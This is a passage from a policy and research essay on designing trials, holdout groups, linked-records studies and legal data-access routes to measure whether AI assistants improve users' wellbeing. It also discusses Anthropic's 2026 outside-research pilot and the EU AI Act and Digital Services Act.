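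- The smallest effect that matters. For an average across all users, 0.02 standard deviations (SD) is a reasonable choice. Nobody would notice so small a change in their own life, but the average would rise by 0.02 SD if 10 million users gained 0.2 SD each and the other 90 million gained nothing.
- Which groups to report separately. These should include people aged 18 to 24, people who live alone, people with symptoms of depression at the start, and the heaviest users.
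- What counts as failure. The assistant fails on an outcome if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below a benefit of 0.02 SD. It also fails if it clearly harms one of the groups, even if the average improves.

Under the rule about groups, a harmless product could fail by chance. Four outcomes in four groups make 16 comparisons, and if these are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will show a statistically significant harm. Researchers could investigate such a result immediately but count it as a failure only if it appears again in a second sample.

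### How many people it takes

A simple rule gives the number of people a trial needs in each of two equal groups:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size (80% power). Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD takes 16 ÷ 0.01 = 1,600 people per group. An effect of 0.02 SD is one-fifth as large, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people, or 40,000 per group.

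With four main outcomes, researchers would normally use a stricter significance threshold of 1.25% for each, which raises the 16 in the rule to about 22. But they can cut the number of participants needed by roughly half if they also survey everyone before the trial and people's first and later answers have a correlation of 0.7.

With 40,000 people per group and no adjustments, the margin of error is about 0.014 SD either way. The researchers could then publish the verdict for each possible result in advance:

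| Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 SD better | 0.026 to 0.054 better | A benefit that matters |
| 0.02 SD better | 0.006 to 0.034 better | A benefit, but perhaps too small to matter |
| No difference | 0.014 worse to 0.014 better | Failure, because any benefit is too small to matter |
| 0.03 SD worse | 0.044 to 0.016 worse | Failure, because the assistant does harm |

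With 1,600 people per group, the margin of error would be about 0.07 SD, so an estimate of no difference would be compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm. A company that ran only small trials could truthfully report for years that it had found no evidence of harm.

### A long-term holdout group

A holdout group consists of randomly chosen users who do not get a product or feature for a time. The company could withhold all new features, such as a more expressive voice or a memory of past conversations, from a random 1% of its users for a year. That group would contain a million people, and researchers could compare them with everyone else.

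The long period matters because small changes add up. Suppose the company makes 20 updates in a year and each one makes users 0.003 SD lonelier. Detecting one such effect would take about 1.8 million people per group, so testing each update separately would probably find nothing wrong. Together the updates make users 0.06 SD lonelier, and about 4,400 people per group are enough to detect that.

A holdout group shows only the effect of features the company has added. If the assistant was making people lonely before the year began, both groups would be equally lonely and the comparison would show no difference. Some people in the holdout group would get the missing features from a rival's assistant, which would make the measured effect too small.

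Surveys can also mislead if the update changes who answers them. If the new voice makes lonely users like the company more and more willing to answer its questions, the updated group will look lonelier than it is. Even if only 10% of people respond, the holdout group will provide 100,000 answers, but a large sample doesn't remove this bias.

### An outside deactivation trial

Researchers can measure the effect of the whole assistant by paying existing users to give it up. An outside team should run this trial and ask people to stop using all AI assistants, so that they don't switch to a rival.

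The trial of ChatGPT users by Zhao and colleagues is a good template and also shows the difficulties. They screened 7,900 people, invited 1,250 and ended up with 625, all of whom used Chrome as their main browser. Among people who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group had stayed off AI throughout, compared with 92% of the one-day group. The researchers had to rely on participants' own reports of using chatbots other than ChatGPT on a phone.

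They expected about 500 people to finish, or 250 per group. By the simple rule, that is enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.25 SD. A trial designed to confirm their estimate of 0.10 SD should be more than six times as large.

A company that ran only a deactivation trial or only a holdout group would leave a large gap in its evidence. A deactivation trial leaves out people who value the assistant too much to stop using it, and its two weeks may be too short for participants to recover a lost skill or friendship. A holdout group includes those people and can run for a year. But its members keep the assistant's basic functions, so only the deactivation trial can measure the effects of those functions.

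### Linked records and regional rollouts

Hospital and tax records can show whether users are ill less often or earn more, without anyone filling in a questionnaire. If 10% of people have an emergency admission in a year, one standard deviation (SD) is 30 percentage points. An effect of 0.02 SD is 0.6 points, or 94 people admitted per 1,000 instead of 100, and detecting it takes about 40,000 people per group. If an AI had 100 million users and one in 100 agreed to link their records, a million people would be available.

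The company should ask for consent before randomly assigning people to the holdout group, because people who have just received a new feature may be more likely to agree. A trusted body, such as a national statistics office, could then match the company's records with the hospitals' by name and date of birth, and replace those details with codes. Researchers would see which group each person was in, roughly how they used the assistant, and whether they went to hospital. They would not need to see any conversations. This arrangement would keep people's illnesses hidden from the company and their conversations hidden from the hospitals.

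None of this would reveal effects on people who don't use the assistant. To measure those, the company could release a major feature in some randomly chosen towns a year before others, and researchers could survey residents in both groups of towns, whether or not they use the assistant.

Neighbours resemble each other, so this takes many more people. If 1% of the variation in life satisfaction is between towns, the required sample grows by this factor:

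1 + (people surveyed per town − 1) × 0.01

With 1,000 people per town, the factor is about 11, so detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 70,000 people per group instead of the usual 6,400. That means 70 towns with the feature and 70 without. Even that may be too few, because a town's average includes many people whom the feature barely affects.

### How the indicators compare

Scored on the five qualities of a good indicator, the main sources of evidence compare roughly as follows:

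| | Measures what matters | Attributable to the AI | Arrives soon | Covers those affected | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing surveys | Good | Good in a trial, otherwise poor | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Health and accident records | Good | Good in a very large trial, otherwise fair | Poor | Good | Good |
| Economic data | Fair | Fair if linked to individuals, otherwise poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
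| Complaints | Fair | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Engagement metrics | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |

Engagement metrics score well on attribution because a company can give a feature to randomly chosen users and see their use change within days. But speed and precision cannot make up for measuring the wrong thing, so adding up the scores would be a mistake. Complaints score similarly but are more useful, because they can reveal a harm that nobody had thought to include among the outcomes.

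Wellbeing surveys and health records complement each other best, because each is strong where the other is weak.

### When sources with different flaws agree

Suppose three studies each have a 30% chance of pointing in the wrong direction. If their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If all three rely on the same misleading questionnaire, that chance is still 30%. Agreement between studies is therefore most convincing when they could go wrong for different reasons, as could a paid deactivation trial, a holdout group with linked hospital records and a regional rollout.

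In a 1965 lecture, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, described a broader way to judge such evidence. He listed nine things to consider when judging whether an association is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, timing, dose, plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experiment and analogy. He did not mean them as a checklist and thought none was indispensable. Later epidemiologists have usually treated timing as essential, since a cause has to come before its effect.

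Some of these viewpoints support the claim that AI assistants make people lonelier. The evidence includes experiments, so it is clear that the change in AI use came before the change in loneliness. The French and American trials agree although they have different weaknesses, and experiments in which people gave up Facebook provide an analogy. There is also a plausible mechanism. Zhao and colleagues found that spending more time with others and enjoying it more after one week could explain part of the later fall in loneliness, although this analysis was exploratory and the result for time only just reached statistical significance.

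The case is weak from Hill's other viewpoints. His example of a strong association was that smokers died of lung cancer nine to ten times as often as non-smokers. Bias could explain an effect of 0.10 SD much more easily than one that large. The evidence on dose is mixed, because people who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping, but people who used it for more minutes a day did not. Loneliness also has many other causes, so the association isn't specific. The evidence as a whole justifies a larger trial but is far weaker than Hill's evidence on smoking.

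### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Very few researchers can see both how people use an assistant and how their lives are going.

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, study its usage data. Anthropic believes this was the first arrangement of its kind at an AI company. Each team wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Claude read the conversations and answered the questions, and the researchers received categories of answers and the percentage of conversations in each.

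The Stanford team found that more than half of conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Anthropic could review the studies only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information, and details that might help people misuse Claude. The teams were otherwise free to publish results that embarrassed the company, which made the studies more independent.

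However, the teams never saw any conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the samples left out Team and Enterprise customers and anyone using Claude through the API, the connection that lets other software use the model. Anthropic edited or removed categories covering about 3% to 4% of conversations in each study because those categories described how users had got around its safeguards. It also dropped one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading categories. Anthropic may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could check its judgement against the conversations.

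Some of the results also depend on Claude's estimates of its own usefulness. METR compared how long tasks took with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI, and early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR checked Claude's estimates against known times from an earlier study and found a correlation. But if Claude always estimated twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect and every estimated speed-up would be twice as large as it should be.

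The pilot's biggest limitation for judging benefit comes from its privacy rules, which required that nobody be able to match the released data to information about the same person held elsewhere. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, so the protection seems to work. But a researcher would need to make that match to find out whether users were healthier a year later. To answer that question, the pilot would have needed a separate group of users who had agreed to have their data matched.

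### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, the data are meant to let providers check that a system still complies with the Act. But a recruitment tool could comply fully and still choose no better employees than a manager would without it.

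The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring duty as applying to AI in some regulated products since August 2026. But most of the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor do not start until December 2027 or later. The amendment that delayed them, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep data and give it access to their systems. The office may use this information only for the purposes of the Act, which do not include proving that a product is beneficial.

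The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is more useful to outside researchers. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator decides on each request, normally within 80 working days, according to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025). Companies cannot automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds. The rules are also meant to help researchers combine the data with other sources.

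On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the decision rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that the obligations start in January 2027. It is unclear how far these obligations will extend to ordinary chats, such as a request for marriage advice that involves no web search.

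Researchers can use this right only to study systemic risks and what companies do about them. These risks include serious harm to physical and mental wellbeing. Such research can still produce evidence of benefit, because a study designed to find out whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier can also show that it makes them less lonely.

Progress has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet obtained access, although the process had opened the previous October. By September, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was using its access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

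A slow legal right is still better than access that depends on goodwill. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. Anthropic could end its programme just as easily. But neither the AI Act's monitoring duty nor the DSA's access rules require a company to create a holdout group, and without one researchers have no trial results to request.

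### Who could run the programme

A national statistics office is probably best placed to join the data, because it already handles confidential records and does not sell AI. Stein and colleagues note that a 2017 law lets Britain's Office for National Statistics require businesses to submit data. They also warn that governments relying on voluntary cooperation may learn most about the companies most willing to share. Under a similar law for AI, a statistics office could collect usage data from every large provider, which would also solve the problem of people who use several assistants.

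Universities could run the trials. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University that plans large trials in which panels of people use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks. Sponsoring organisations pay for the trials, and the results are meant to be comparable across sectors. Sharing trials makes sense because few hospitals or schools could afford their own. But FRAME's participants do chosen tasks in a controlled setting, so the trials can show whether an assistant creates extra work but not whether someone's life is better a year later.

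### Are the objections decisive?

Privacy is the most serious objection to linking records. Someone who knows a person could identify them from a coded file showing heavy late-night use followed by a psychiatric admission, even if the file contained no conversations. Stein and Dunlop add that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. A statistics office should therefore receive only broad measures of use, such as hours per month on health questions, and only from people who have agreed. The evidence will be less representative, because those who agree will probably be more trusting than average, but protecting privacy justifies that.

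The cost is easier to defend. Zhao and colleagues offered each person $22.25 for completing all the surveys, plus $80 for abstaining for two weeks or $5.71 for doing so for one day. At those rates, and allowing for a fifth of participants dropping out, payments would total at most about $260,000 for a trial that could detect an effect of 0.10 SD, and about $6.5 million for one that could detect 0.02 SD. The larger sum is less than seven cents for each of the assistant's 100 million users. Salaries and software would add to this, and a trial lasting months would cost much more, but a company with that many users could afford it.

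Withholding a useful tool could also harm people. Researchers should therefore exclude people who depend on an assistant, such as a blind user who relies on it to read letters, from deactivation trials. This concern is a much weaker objection to delaying a new feature for 1% of users, because the company does not yet know whether the feature helps or harms them. Releasing it to everyone at once exposes more people to the same uncertainty and leaves no comparison group for measuring its effect. Security fixes and protections for people in crisis should go to everyone immediately.

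A company may also replace a model before the results arrive. Researchers can partly address this by testing the assistant as a service that keeps changing, much as people experience it, and by recruiting new participants every quarter. With 10,000 people per group each quarter, they could detect an effect of 0.04 SD in three months and 0.02 SD after a year. If the quarterly estimates drifted downwards, researchers would have reason to suspect that recent versions were less beneficial. The annual average would still combine different models, so the effects of a good version and a bad one could cancel each other out.

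The hardest objection to answer is that firms would be judging their own products. Even if outsiders do the analysis, the company controls the assistant during the trial. Notes on *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* give the example of Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 American election, in which undisclosed changes to Meta's algorithms could have biased the results. An AI company could similarly make its assistant more cautious for the few months of the trial.

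Companies could pay into a common fund whose administrators choose the researchers, since Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. Schwartz and colleagues mention adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree design a study together. A company's scientists and its critics could agree in advance on which outcomes to measure and what would count as failure, which would make it harder for either side to dismiss the result. The company should also have to log every change to the assistant during the trial and let auditors check the log, so that it could not secretly improve the product for the test and then change it back.
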